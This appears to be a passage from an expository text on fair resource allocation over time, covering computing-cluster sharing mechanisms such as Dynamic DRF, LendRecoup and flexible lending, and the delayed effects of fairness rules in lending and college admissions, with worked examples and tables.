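In a shared computing cluster, users who have already received resources are still there when new users arrive. Kash, Procaccia and Shah (2013), in *No Agent Left Behind*, study an allocator that can give existing users more later but can never take anything back. It knows that $n$ users will come, but not what they will need. Each user needs several resources, such as processors and memory, in fixed proportions, so extra memory is useless without more processors to match.

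Kash and his co-authors want four properties to hold after every arrival:

- Every user present is at least as well off as with $1/n$ of each resource.
- Nobody envies anyone else.
- Nobody can gain by misreporting their needs.
- When $k$ users are present, no other division of a $k/n$ share of each resource would make one of them better off without making another worse off.

Envy-freeness and the efficiency condition conflict as soon as there are three users and two resources. Suppose the first user needs nine times as large a share of the processors as of the memory, and the second needs the reverse. Once both have arrived, efficiency requires the allocator to hand out at least two thirds of one resource. At least one of them must then have at least 60% of the resource they need most. If the first user does, and the third user has the same needs as the first, at most 40% of the processors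 are left for the third, who envies the first.

Kash and colleagues propose two ways to resolve the conflict between efficiency and envy-freeness. Dynamic DRF keeps the efficiency condition and weakens envy-freeness. After each arrival, it gives more to the users with the smallest shares of their most-needed resource until $k/n$ of some resource is in use. A newcomer may envy an earlier user, but only if that user has received nothing since the newcomer arrived.

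Cautious LP keeps envy-freeness and weakens efficiency. It gives the users present as much as it can while ensuring that it can still avoid envy whatever later users need. It cannot check every possible future, but Kash and colleagues prove that it only has to consider those in which all the newcomers have the same needs as one of the users already present.

In the example, let $x$ be the share of their most-needed resource that each of the first two users gets. If the third user is a copy of the first, the three will need $x+x/9+x$ of the processors. This can't exceed 1, so $x$ can be at most 9/19, or about 47%.

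| Mechanism | Each of the first two users | Third user, if identical to the first | Processors held back before the third arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic DRF | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| Cautious LP | 47% | 47% | 47% |

To rule out envy, the allocator must therefore keep nearly half the processors for the last of three users. Reserving only the one-third that user is entitled to is not enough, because the first two users have such different needs that they can both get well over a third of what they need most.

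Both mechanisms satisfy the other two properties, as long as every user needs some of each resource. Kash and colleagues tested them on demands sampled from seven hours of work on a Google cluster, with 20 and 100 users. The users' shares added up to nearly the same total under both. Dynamic DRF gave the worst-off user more at first, but Cautious LP did better later and came close to the best possible result by the last arrival.

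Reserving too much does less harm with processors than on a food truck. If the last user needs less than expected, the allocator can still give the spare processors to users who arrived earlier. Those users have to wait, but the processors need not go to waste.

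## Lending resources now and getting them back later

Three labs buy one server each and pool them. Unlike the food truck, the pool has its full capacity again every morning, and unused server time can't be saved for the next day, so the allocator gains nothing by holding servers back. It has to decide who may use the servers their owners don't need today, and whether those owners can claim anything in return later.

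The obvious rule, which computer scientists call static max-min fairness, is to apply max-min fairness to each day separately. The allocator raises every lab's allocation equally, stopping for any lab that has what it needs, until the servers run out. Zahedi and Freeman (2026) give an example of the rule's consequences in *Credit Fairness*. In their example, half a server can mean one server for half the day.

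| Lab | Servers needed on days 1, 2 and 3 | Servers received | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4 |
| B | 2, 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1 | 4 |
| C | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

Each of the three labs needs six server-days in total, but A and B each get four times as much server time as C. C lends its server for two days, and when it has work to do, it gets no more than the labs that borrowed from it.

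The gap grows with the number of members sharing the pool. If nine of ten labs need two servers a day for ten days, and the tenth needs 20 on the last day, the nine get 11 server-days each and the tenth gets one. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023), which presents a scheduler that keeps a record of past lending, proves that the ratio between the amounts received by members with the same average need can grow in proportion to the number of members.

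### What the per-round rule does well

Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Proportional Sharing*, judge such pools by three properties:

- **Sharing incentives:** an honest member gets at least as much use from the pool as it would have had from its own share.
- **Strategyproofness:** no member can gain by misreporting its needs.
- **Pareto efficiency:** in such a pool, this means that no server goes unused while some lab could use it.

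If $e_i$ is member $i$'s own share, $d_{i,t}$ its need in round $t$ and $a_{i,t}$ what it receives, sharing incentives require

$$\sum_{t}\min(a_{i,t},d_{i,t})\ \ge\ \sum_{t}\min(e_i,d_{i,t})$$

after every round. A lab that fares worse than this has a reason to leave the pool. Strategyproofness matters because an allocator can only be efficient with respect to the needs that members report.

Static max-min fairness has all three properties as long as servers beyond a lab's need are worthless to it. A lab that gets everything it needs can't gain from a false report. If a lab gets less than it needs, no other lab has more, so claiming a larger need wouldn't get it another server, and claiming a smaller need could only reduce its allocation. Today's report doesn't affect tomorrow's allocation, because the rule doesn't use past reports or allocations. Sharing incentives follow from this, because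 a lab could always secure its own server by claiming to need exactly one, and an honest report serves it at least as well.

### Equalizing the running totals

Dynamic max-min fairness corrects this rule greedily. Each day, the allocator makes the labs' cumulative totals as equal as it can without giving any lab more than it needs. In the example, A and B each have three server-days after two days and C has none, so C gets all three servers on the last day and every lab ends with three server-days.

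But this rule can leave a lab worse off than if it had never joined. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, three labs contribute three servers each. For nine days, A needs one server, B needs two and C needs six, so every lab gets what it needs. On the tenth day, A and B can each use nine servers and C can use six. A has the lowest total so far, with 9 server-days against 18 for B and 54 for C, so it gets all nine servers. B ends with 18 server-days, although its own three servers would have given it 21. It lent a server on each of the first nine days and got nothing back, because A had used even less.

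Taking past allocations into account also gives labs a reason to lie. Suppose the pool has three servers. Lab A can use all three every day, lab B on days 1 and 3, and lab C on day 2.

| A's report for day 1 | A's allocations | Total of A | Total of B | Total of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs three servers (true) | 1.5, 0.75, 1.125 | 3.375 | 3.375 | 2.25 |
| Needs none (false) | 0, 1.5, 2.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.5 |

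A gives up its allocation on day 1, so it starts day 2 with a total of zero and gets half of that day's servers instead of a quarter. B has used three server-days by then, so A also has priority on day 3. C bears the whole loss, although it was not involved on day 1.

### Giving lenders priority

Zahedi and Freeman propose credit fairness as a standard for repaying lenders without requiring equal totals. Each lab has a balance of credits $c_i$ that starts at zero. Its credit-adjusted share is $e_i+c_i$, which is its own share plus what the pool owes it or minus what it owes the pool. A rule is credit fair if some way of keeping these balances satisfies five conditions:

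1. A lab that uses less than its own share doesn't lose credits and gains at most the difference. A lab that uses more doesn't gain credits and loses at most the excess.
2. If the other labs together use more than they contributed, the remaining lab gains at least one credit for each extra unit.
3. The total number of credits never grows.
4. A lab that isn't in debt gets at least its own share if it needs that much. A lab in debt gets at least its share minus the debt, if it needs that much.
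5. No lab gets more than its credit-adjusted share (or more than zero, if that share is negative) while another gets less than it needs and less than its own credit-adjusted share.

Static max-min fairness violates the fifth condition in the original three-day example. By day 3, C has two credits and a credit-adjusted share of three, while A and B each owe one credit and have credit-adjusted shares of zero. The rule still gives each lab one server.

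Credit fairness does not require anyone to lend. If every lab kept its own server, all balances would stay at zero and the conditions would hold, even though many servers would sit idle. But credit fairness and efficiency together imply sharing incentives. Zahedi and Freeman prove that, when both hold, a lab's total use plus its credits is always at least what its own share would have provided. A lab can get less than its own share on a given day only while it is in debt, and that day's repayment never raises its balance above zero, so its total use is still at least what it would have had alone.

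### The LendRecoup mechanism

Zahedi and Freeman's mechanism, LendRecoup, is both credit fair and efficient. Each day, it works as follows:

1. If there are enough servers for every reported need, every lab gets what it needs. Spare servers go to labs that are using less than their own share, so those labs earn no credit for capacity that nobody borrowed.
2. If there is a shortage, each lab has a claim equal to its need or its credit-adjusted share, whichever is smaller, but never less than zero.
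3. If the claims add up to at least the supply, the labs divide the servers in proportion to their own shares, and no lab gets more than its claim.
4. If the claims add up to less than the supply, every lab gets its claim. The rest goes to labs that need more, starting with those that have the lowest running totals relative to their shares.
5. Each lab's balance then changes by its own share minus what it received.

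On the original three-day example, the calculation is as follows, with the figures for A, B and C in that order.

| Day | Credits at the start | Credit-adjusted shares | Claims | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |
| 3 | −1, −1, 2 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 0, 3 |

Everyone ends with three server-days and a balance of zero, the same result as under dynamic max-min fairness. The two rules differ in the ten-day example, where by the last day A has 18 credits, B has 9 and C owes 27.

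| Rule | Allocation on day 10 | Totals of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab keeps its own servers | 3, 3, 3 | 12, 21, 30 |
| Static max-min | 3, 3, 3 | 12, 21, 57 |
| Dynamic max-min | 9, 0, 0 | 18, 18, 54 |
| LendRecoup | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 13.5, 22.5, 54 |

Both lenders do better under LendRecoup than they would alone. But the worst-off lab's total is 13.5 under LendRecoup and 18 under dynamic max-min fairness, so the better rule depends on what the labs think they owe one another. If they joined to make better use of their own machines, B has a stronger complaint about ending below 21 than A has about ending below 18.

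Credits give a lender priority but don't guarantee quick repayment. A has twice as many credits as B on day 10 but gets the same number of servers, because each can use all nine and their own shares are equal. C still owes 24 credits afterwards. If A and B stay busy, C may get nothing from the pool for days, but if it left, it would have its own three servers. Sharing incentives compare a lab's whole record with what it would have had alone, so they don't stop a debtor from leaving. A real pool would need some other way to enforce the debt.

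### Why credit fairness rewards false reports

LendRecoup isn't strategyproof. In the example where A hides its need on day 1, the lie raises A's total from 3.375 to 3.75 under LendRecoup too. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no anonymous rule can be credit fair, efficient and strategyproof at once. An anonymous rule treats labs with the same record the same way, whatever their names are.

Their proof uses three labs with one server each over five days.

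| Lab | Servers needed | Allocation if A is honest | Allocation if A claims no need on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 1.5, 0, 0, 3 |
| B | 3, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 1.5, 2, 2, 0 |

Any rule that is anonymous, efficient and credit fair must make these allocations. If A is honest, C is the only lender on day 1, so C gets the spare server on day 2. On day 5, A has two credits and B has none. B is not in debt, so it keeps its own server, and A gets the other two.

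If A claims to need nothing on day 1, B takes all three servers. A and C have then each lent one server and each need two, so anonymity requires an even split on day 2. B still owes one credit on day 5, which reduces its credit-adjusted share to zero, so A gets all three servers. A therefore gives up one server-day at the start and gets back one and a half, which raises its total from 4 to 4.5.

Any two of the three main properties are compatible. Static max-min fairness is efficient and strategyproof, LendRecoup is credit fair and efficient, and letting every lab keep its own server is credit fair and strategyproof. Zahedi and Freeman don't know whether a rule that treats labs differently based on their names could satisfy all three.

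LendRecoup does satisfy a weaker condition called online strategyproofness, as does dynamic max-min fairness. Under this condition, a lab can't get more use out of today's allocation by misreporting today's need, so lying can only benefit it later.

### When members know their needs in advance

Credits help labs that lend before they borrow, but some labs need the most at the start. Suppose C needs its six servers on day 1 of the original example instead of day 3. No lab has credits yet, so each lab gets one server that day. A and B share all the servers on the next two days. The totals are again 4, 4 and 1 under static max-min fairness, dynamic max-min fairness and LendRecoup. C ends with two credits it has no use for.

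Li, Plaxton and Sinha (2021) use a similar example in *Egalitarian Resource Sharing Over Multiple Rounds* to show the value of planning. An allocator who knew the schedule would give C all three servers on day 1 and divide the rest between A and B, so that each lab got three server-days. With $n$ labs and no planning, the lab that needs servers early may get only $1/n$ of what a planner would give it.

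Planning can also remove the incentive to lie. Li and colleagues study a rule in which every member reports all its needs at the outset. The allocator then makes the lowest total as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. They prove that no group of members can misreport in a way that helps one of them without harming another in the group. In the example where A hid its need on day 1, the planner would give each lab three server-days whether or not A lied. If A lied, B would get the servers on day 1 and A would get those on day 3. Taking other rounds into account therefore doesn't by itself make lying worthwhile. The greedy rule can be manipulated because it settles each day's allocation before the next day's needs are known.

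Even this planner doesn't guarantee sharing incentives. It guarantees a member only half of what the member's own share would have provided, and Li and colleagues prove that no rule that always maximizes the lowest total can guarantee more. If the planner instead maximizes the lowest total among allocations that satisfy sharing incentives, it is no longer strategyproof. These results assume that members can predict their needs exactly, which may be realistic for a published observing schedule but hardly for a busy computing cluster.

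### Tests on computing demand

Zahedi and Freeman tested the rules on May 2011 records of processor requests in a Google cluster of about 12,500 machines. Each of their 50 simulations had 50 members and 500 rounds of 15 minutes. They set each member's own share equal to its average demand. The table gives averages over the simulations, with Nash welfare measured by a weighted sum of logarithms.

| Measure | Static max-min | Dynamic max-min | LendRecoup |
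|---|---|---|---|
| Members worse off than with their own share | 0% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Lowest utility relative to the member's own share | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Worst-off member compared with the median, by utility per unit of share | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Worst-off member compared with the median, by gain from sharing | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Nash welfare relative to fixed shares | 1.017 | 1.019 | 1.018 |

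Total utility was the same under all three rules, because each is efficient. Dynamic max-min fairness left more than a third of members worse off than they would have been alone, though the hardest-hit member lost only about 4% on average. Karma, with half of each member's share guaranteed, produced almost the same results.

In the third row, the two rules with memory score best, with dynamic max-min fairness ahead of LendRecoup. However, a member with consistently low demand scores badly on this measure under any rule. The fourth row corrects for this by comparing each member with what it would have had alone, and there the three rules score too similarly to rank. The simulations are therefore good evidence that LendRecoup avoids losses from sharing, but weak evidence that it treats members more equally than static max-min fairness. They also treat the recorded requests as the members' true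 needs, so they don't measure how much anyone could have gained by lying.

### How much the manipulation matters

In *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2021) show that under dynamic max-min fairness, a member never gains by exaggerating its need and can raise its total by at most 50% by hiding a need. In the worst example they found, the gain approaches 41% as the number of members grows.

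The 50% limit holds because the members who benefit from a lie can't together gain more than the total the liar would have received by being honest, and the liar can keep at most half of that combined gain. Whenever the liar takes something from another member in a later round, that member has gained at least as much from the lie. In the three-day example, A and B each gain 0.375 server-days from A's lie. The proof doesn't cover LendRecoup, and the possible gain is sometimes much larger when members need several resources, such as processors and memory, in different proportions.

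Lying is also risky. If B needs nothing on day 3, A ends up with 4.5 server-days by lying, compared with 5.25 by telling the truth. A should therefore lie only if it is more than two thirds sure that B will need servers that day. Vuppalapati and colleagues prove that in large pools, a user who lies based on a wrong forecast can lose most of its allocation.

A member can also lose out because of how others behave. Fikioris, Banerjee and Tardos (2023), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Allocation via Dynamic Max-min Fairness*, study a single resource, such as a telescope, that goes each night to whichever team asking for it has had the fewest nights. Suppose 50 teams share it equally, and the value of a night to one team is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of other nights. However the other teams behave, if that team asks on its best 20% of nights, it gets at least 80%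 of the value it would get from freely choosing its best 2% of nights, minus a fixed amount that becomes negligible over a long period. The guarantee is weaker when needs are predictable, because rivals can then ask on the nights when the team is likely to need the telescope most. Needs may be predictable in practice, since Freeman and colleagues found that demand in the Google cluster was highly correlated from one 15-minute interval to the next.

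When members can't forecast one another's needs, these limits make manipulation seem less dangerous than a gap that grows with the size of the pool. The case for the per-round rule is stronger when members can see one another's schedules.

Guaranteeing every member its own share each day would restore sharing incentives under dynamic max-min fairness, and the 50% limit on gains from lying would still hold. But it would stop lenders from getting back what they lent. In the original example, A and B would each keep one server on day 3, so the totals would again be 4, 4 and 1. Guaranteeing half a server instead would make the totals 3.5, 3.5 and 2.

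The per-round rule also loses its advantage if spare servers have some value. A lab with no urgent work might still run duplicate copies of its tasks in case one fails. Suppose A and B own one server each, A needs two, and B has only minor uses like this for a server. Static max-min fairness gives both servers to A, so B does better by claiming to need one. Freeman and colleagues prove that in this setting, an efficient rule can satisfy neither sharing incentives nor strategyproofness.

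Their flexible lending mechanism gives up some efficiency to discourage lying. Each member starts with enough tokens to receive exactly as many units as it contributes over the whole period, and it spends one token on every unit it receives, needed or not. Because the total is fixed, a member that lies can only exchange a unit it needs for one that is worth no more to it. The mechanism loses efficiency when C's large need comes on day 1. A and B then run short of tokens on the last day, so C receives two servers it doesn't need, and the labs get 3, 3 and 1 server-days of full value.

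In simulations on the Google data, flexible lending achieved 97% of the total utility of static max-min fairness when members reported honestly. The worst-affected member got 98% of what its own share would have provided, although the theory guarantees only half. Freeman and colleagues also prove that flexible lending becomes fully efficient over a long enough period if members are alike and demand is independent from round to round. With ten members, however, their bound gives no guarantee until the pool has run for a billion rounds.

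For pools that must guarantee both sharing incentives and strategyproofness, Freeman and colleagues propose that members alternate between borrowing from one another for one or two rounds and repaying over the same number of rounds. In their simulations, this did better than fixed shares but worse than flexible lending. Longer periods would allow more useful loans, but with three rounds of borrowing, a member can already gain by understating its need.

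## When an allocation changes the people who receive it

A bank loan affects a borrower's future access to credit, because repaying makes it easier to borrow again and defaulting makes it harder. An allocator that equalizes loans now may therefore widen the gap between borrowers later, while one that ignores the gap may pass up loans that would have recovered their cost. Some simulated environments have the same feature, such as those in which early winners gain speed. Other allocations lack it. Lending a lab a server for a day, for example, doesn't change how much computing the lab will need next week.

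### Lending by credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a bank that lends to people from two groups, A and B. The bank sets a minimum credit score for each group. If $\rho(x)$ is the chance that somebody with score $x$ repays, the bank's expected profit from a loan and the expected change in the borrower's score are

$$u(x)=u_+\rho(x)+u_-\big(1-\rho(x)\big),\qquad \Delta(x)=c_+\rho(x)+c_-\big(1-\rho(x)\big).$$

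People the bank refuses keep their current score. In the paper's simulations, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even when the chance of repayment is 80%.

As the bank lends to more of a group, starting with the highest scores, the group's average score change rises at first, peaks when the next applicant has a two-thirds chance of repaying, and then falls, eventually below zero. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. A bank that only wants profit stops before the peak, because the chance of repayment must be higher for the bank to expect a profit than for the borrower's score to rise on average. Such a bank never lowers a group's average score, but it turns away some people whom a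 loan would probably have helped.

Two common fairness rules move the bank along this curve. Demographic parity requires it to lend to the same share of each group, while equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Both are forms of per-round fairness, and the bank still maximizes profit subject to them.

### How equal lending rates can lower scores

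Suppose group A consists of four kinds of applicants. Profit is in units of what one repaid loan earns.

| Applicants | Share of group A | Chance of repayment | Expected profit | Expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 90% | 0.5 | +52.5 |
| Fair | 20% | 70% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| Weak | 30% | 50% | −1.5 | −37.5 |
| Poor | 30% | 30% | −2.5 | −82.5 |

In group B, 80% of applicants are strong and 20% are weak. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to the strong applicants in both groups, and the average score in group A rises by 10.5 points.

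Now suppose A makes up 10% of the population and the bank must lend to both groups at the same rate. Lending to 80% of A costs the bank 0.08 per person in the whole population, while cutting B's rate to 20% would cost 0.27, and no rate in between costs less. The bank therefore lends to 80% of A, including all the weak applicants and a third of the poor ones. The average score in A falls by 7.5 points.

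This result depends heavily on the size of the group, because bad loans to a small group are cheap for the bank.

| A's share of the population | Loans to A under demographic parity | Average score change in A | Loans to A under equal opportunity | Average score change in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | −7.5 | 77% | −5.2 |
| 10% | 80% | −7.5 | 70% | +0.75 |
| 24% | 70% | +0.75 | 40% | +12 |
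| 40% | 40% | +12 | 40% | +12 |

Liu and colleagues distinguish active harm, in which the average score falls, from relative harm, in which it rises by less than it would have without the rule. The example includes both, as well as cases in which each rule helps. Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can produce any of these results, and that neither is better in every setting. Equal opportunity does better in the example because it compares only people who would repay, and A has fewer of them.

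Even where parity helps A, it may hurt B. When A is 40% of the population, the bank meets the rule partly by halving its lending rate in B. Parity then raises A's gain from 10.5 points to 12, but lowers B's average gain from 42 points to 21. *From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (2018) studies this tradeoff over the long run. If the institution accepts too few qualified people, the groups are certain to become equal, but the population as a whole may become less qualified. If it instead accepts some unqualified people, equality isn't guaranteed, but if the groups do become equal, the population is more qualified.

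When inequality within the disadvantaged group is high, equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to that group than it would without any rule. Suppose 30% of A have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 5% chance, while half of B have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance. A profit-maximizing bank lends to 30% of A and 50% of B, and so reaches 89% of the people in A who would repay but only 64% of those in B. Unless A is more than about nine tenths of the population, the most profitable way to equalize these two percentages is to cut lending in A to 22% of the group.

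### Measurement error and real credit scores

A bank that underestimates a group's scores will lend too little to it, so a fairness rule can help the group more. In the example with A at 40% of the population, suppose the bank mistakes half of A's strong applicants for fair ones. Without a rule, it lends to 10% of A, and A's average score rises by 5.25 points. With parity, the average still rises by 12 points, so the benefit of the rule grows from 1.5 points to 6.75. Liu and colleagues prove that underestimation reduces lending under profit maximization and demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if the errors meet an extra condition.

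They also simulated the rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with white borrowers as 82% of the population and Black borrowers as 18%. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit maximization both raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the three rules lowered it, because the bank then needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even and so lends cautiously to both groups.

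The scores and repayment rates are real, but the 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions. The simulation therefore shows that parity could harm a population with these scores, but not that any lender's parity policy has done so. It also covers only one round of lending.

### When the short-sighted choice is to correct too little

In the four-type example, the profit-maximizing bank lends to 20% of A, while the outcome curve peaks at 40%. Liu and colleagues suggest aiming for the peak, within a limit on how much profit the bank may lose. Lending to the fair applicants in A as well would cost the bank everything it earns from the strong ones, but its lending to B could stay the same.

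If borrowers come back, however, some of that cost is an investment. Suppose repaying a loan raises a fair applicant's chance of repayment to 90% from then on, and the bank never lends to a defaulter again. The first loan costs 0.5 on average. Seven times in ten, the applicant repays it and then brings in an average of 0.5 per round until the first default. The expected gain is therefore 0.35 in the next round and 0.315 in the one after, so on average the loan pays for itself within two more rounds, but a bank that judges each round separately will never make it.

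The case is even stronger for applicants at the break-even point. A first loan to somebody with an 80% chance of repaying costs nothing on average, so any later improvement is a net gain. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use this in a theorem in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. Their lender minimizes a weighted sum of its own losses and unfairness, both measured on today's population. They then evaluate each policy on the population it creates. Suppose fairness means helping the worse-off group, and applicants at the break-even point end up in a state that costs the lender less if they get the loan than if they are refused. Then for every fairness weight below some positive level, some fairer policy would have left both the lender and the worse-off group at least as well off, and one of them better off.

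If fairness instead means closing the gap between groups, the lender may also reject more people from the advantaged group. The theorem then needs two more conditions: the lender must gain more from one group than it loses on the other, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the advantaged one.

Valdrighi and colleagues warn against treating a lender's gain as evidence that borrowers have benefited. Suppose a lender counts a wrongful refusal as an error equal to a default. If an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender will be wrong half the time whether it lends or refuses. If the applicant borrows, defaults and drops to a 20% chance, the lender can refuse next time and be wrong only one time in five. Its decisions become more accurate because the borrower is worse off. This problem disappears when wrongful refusals don't count as errors, and the theorem then only requires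 repayment to make break-even borrowers more reliable. With refusals treated this way, very small fairness weights were indeed a mistake in their tests on American credit scores.

### Opportunities passed down through generations

Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, reach a similar conclusion about a society that has no interest in equality. The society can offer an opportunity, such as a university place, to a fraction $\alpha$ of each generation. Ability $a$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. A disadvantaged person succeeds with probability $\sigma a$ and an advantaged one with probability $\sigma a+\tau$. In the basic model, the children of disadvantaged people who succeed are born advantaged. The society maximizes the number of successes over all generations, with each generation counting $\gamma$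 times as much as the one before it.

For a single generation, the best policy applies the same minimum probability of success to everyone. Suppose half the population is disadvantaged, $\alpha=0.3$, $\sigma=0.8$ and $\tau=0.2$. The common threshold is then 0.66. For one generation, the society could instead set the threshold at 0.60 for the disadvantaged and 0.72 for the advantaged, then return to a common threshold. The table compares the number of successes per 100,000 people.

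| Generation | Common threshold throughout | Lower threshold for the disadvantaged in generation 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,025 | 23,800 | −225 |
| 2 | 24,398 | 24,531 | +133 |
| 3 | 24,682 | 24,785 | +103 |
| 4 | 24,904 | 24,986 | +82 |

The correction makes up for its initial losses by the third generation if all generations count equally. A smaller correction, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.67, does so by the second, since the society loses 6 successes in the first generation and gains 23 in the next. The first few exchanges lose almost no successes because the people who trade places at the margin are almost equally likely to succeed, while each additional success in the disadvantaged group has a lasting benefit. A common threshold is therefore too strict on the disadvantaged group for any society that cares about later generations, provided some members of that group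 are good enough to compete for places.

That condition matters. Heidari and Kleinberg prove that the society favours disadvantaged applicants only while their share of the population is above a tipping point $\phi^*$. If $k=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ measures the society's patience, the tipping point is

$$\phi^*=1-\frac{\alpha\sigma}{2\tau}\Big(1+\sqrt{1+2\tau k}\Big),$$

except that it is zero when this expression is negative and can't exceed $1-\alpha$.

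In the example above, $\phi^*$ is zero, so the society keeps favouring the disadvantaged until almost no one is left in that group. If there are places for only 10% of the population, $\phi^*$ is 56% when $\gamma=0.5$ and 37% when $\gamma=0.9$, and it reaches zero only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.974. Below $\phi^*$, the society offers the disadvantaged no places, because there are enough advantaged applicants with better prospects. Maximizing total success over the long term can therefore justify more correction than maximizing it over the short term, but it can also leave more than a third of the population permanently excluded.

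### The price of fairness over one round and many

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how much profit a lender must give up if fairness means keeping the groups' average scores close together after the loans. Like Liu and colleagues, they assume that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable for the lender than to help the borrower. They sort applicants into those whose loans would both help them and be profitable, those whose loans would do neither, and "investment candidates", whose loans would help them but lose the lender money. Without the assumption there would also be "extractive candidates", whose loans make money for the lender but lower their own scores.

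Over one round, the price of fairness can be close to 100%. Suppose groups A and B are the same size. Everyone in A has a score of 51 and is certain to repay, while everyone in B has a score of 50 and a 52.4% chance of repaying. Repaying raises a person's score by 10 points, and defaulting lowers it by 10. A default costs the lender 1.1 times what a repaid loan earns, so the lender just breaks even on B. If the groups' average scores may differ by at most two points, lending to all of B raises its average only to about 50.5, so A's average can rise to at most 52.5. The lender can then serve only 15% of A and loses 85% of its profit. If the averages may differ by at most one point, it loses 95%.

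Jabbari and Wang prove that the worst-case price is at least $1-O(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is now the permitted difference between the averages. In their proof, as in the example, the lender complies by refusing good loans to A.

The example is extreme, because the chance of repayment jumps from 52% to 100% with a one-point increase in score. A second proof shows that the price can stay high even when the two groups differ in only a small fraction of their members, provided the permitted gap is small compared with that fraction.

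Jabbari and Wang find that a simple investment policy can make the price small over many rounds. The lender keeps selecting everyone a loan is expected to help, as long as they keep repaying. Nearly all of them eventually reach the maximum score, where they are as profitable as anyone can be. The early losses are a fixed amount, so if they equal 20 rounds of profit, they are 20% of the profit from 100 rounds but 2% of the profit from 1,000. The gap between the groups narrows because people at the maximum score can't rise further. In the limit, the price is at most proportional to the chance that a selected borrower fails to repay.

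This result rests on strong assumptions. Everyone the policy selects must have a tiny chance of failure, perhaps 1% or less if A's initial advantage is 10 points on a scale of 100. At that failure rate, a lender would lose money on an investment candidate only if a default cost at least 99 times what a repaid loan earned, so there would be hardly anybody to invest in. The permitted gap must also be large enough to cover the people the policy never selects.

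Another version of the theorem doesn't need the limit on failures, but it assumes that each person receives many trial loans before every decision. With 1,000 rounds and score changes of plus or minus 2, that is about 140 loans per person per round. It also assumes that a loan raises every borrower's expected score, which rules out the harm that Liu and colleagues describe.

Jabbari and Wang simulated a million people over 100 rounds. The investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more than three alternatives, including one that maximized immediate profit. But with the parameters they list for this population, a loan is profitable above a 50% chance of success and helps the borrower only above 87.5%. This violates their own assumption, so the simulation is weak support for the theorem.

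### When nobody knows how people will respond

All these policies depend on how an allocation changes its recipients. *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) shows how much this matters in a model of college admissions. Societal bias multiplies every disadvantaged applicant's chance of success by a factor $s$, where 1 means no bias. The paper considers two ways admissions could change $s$. Under representation dynamics, bias shrinks when the college admits more disadvantaged students, who serve as role models. Under relative success dynamics, it shrinks when admitted disadvantaged students do well compared with the others.

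Suppose $s$ is 0.9, disadvantaged applicants make up 30% of the pool, and the college has places for 15% of all applicants. The paper's formulas, with its default weight of 0.7 on outside influences, give the next value of $s$ as follows.

| Minimum chance of success for disadvantaged applicants | Next $s$, representation | Next $s$, relative success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.765 (equal admission rates) | 1.00 | 0.970 |
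| 0.823 (same minimum for both groups) | 0.87 | 0.984 |
| 0.860 (stricter than for the others) | 0.79 | 0.993 |

Lowering the admission threshold eliminates the bias under one theory but slows its decline under the other, so a college that relies on the wrong theory will adjust the threshold in the wrong direction.

Segal and colleagues also computed the policies that maximize the number of successful students, with different weights on the future. Policies that gave the future more weight were fairer over one round but produced fewer successful students. Over 150 rounds, they were fairer and produced more successful students, although the differences in success were only a few percent.

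When the college had to learn the dynamics as it went, the policies that lost the fewest successes weren't always the fairest. Averaging over several plausible theories usually worked better than acting on one picked at random. It is hard to recommend planning for the worst of several theories as a way to improve fairness. Under representation dynamics, one version of this cautious policy was the fairest of all and another was the least fair, though they differed only in whether they considered three theories or five.

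Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, introduce ELF, an algorithm that learns from records of what happened to people after earlier decisions instead of modelling the dynamics. ELF reweights these records to estimate what a new decision rule would have done. Suppose the old rule approved a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time, and two years later those it approved were saving 10% of their income and those it refused were saving 6%, for an average of 6.8%. If the new rule would approve 60% of such applicants, ELF gives each approved case a weight of 3 and each refused case a weight of 0.5, and estimates an average of 8.4%.

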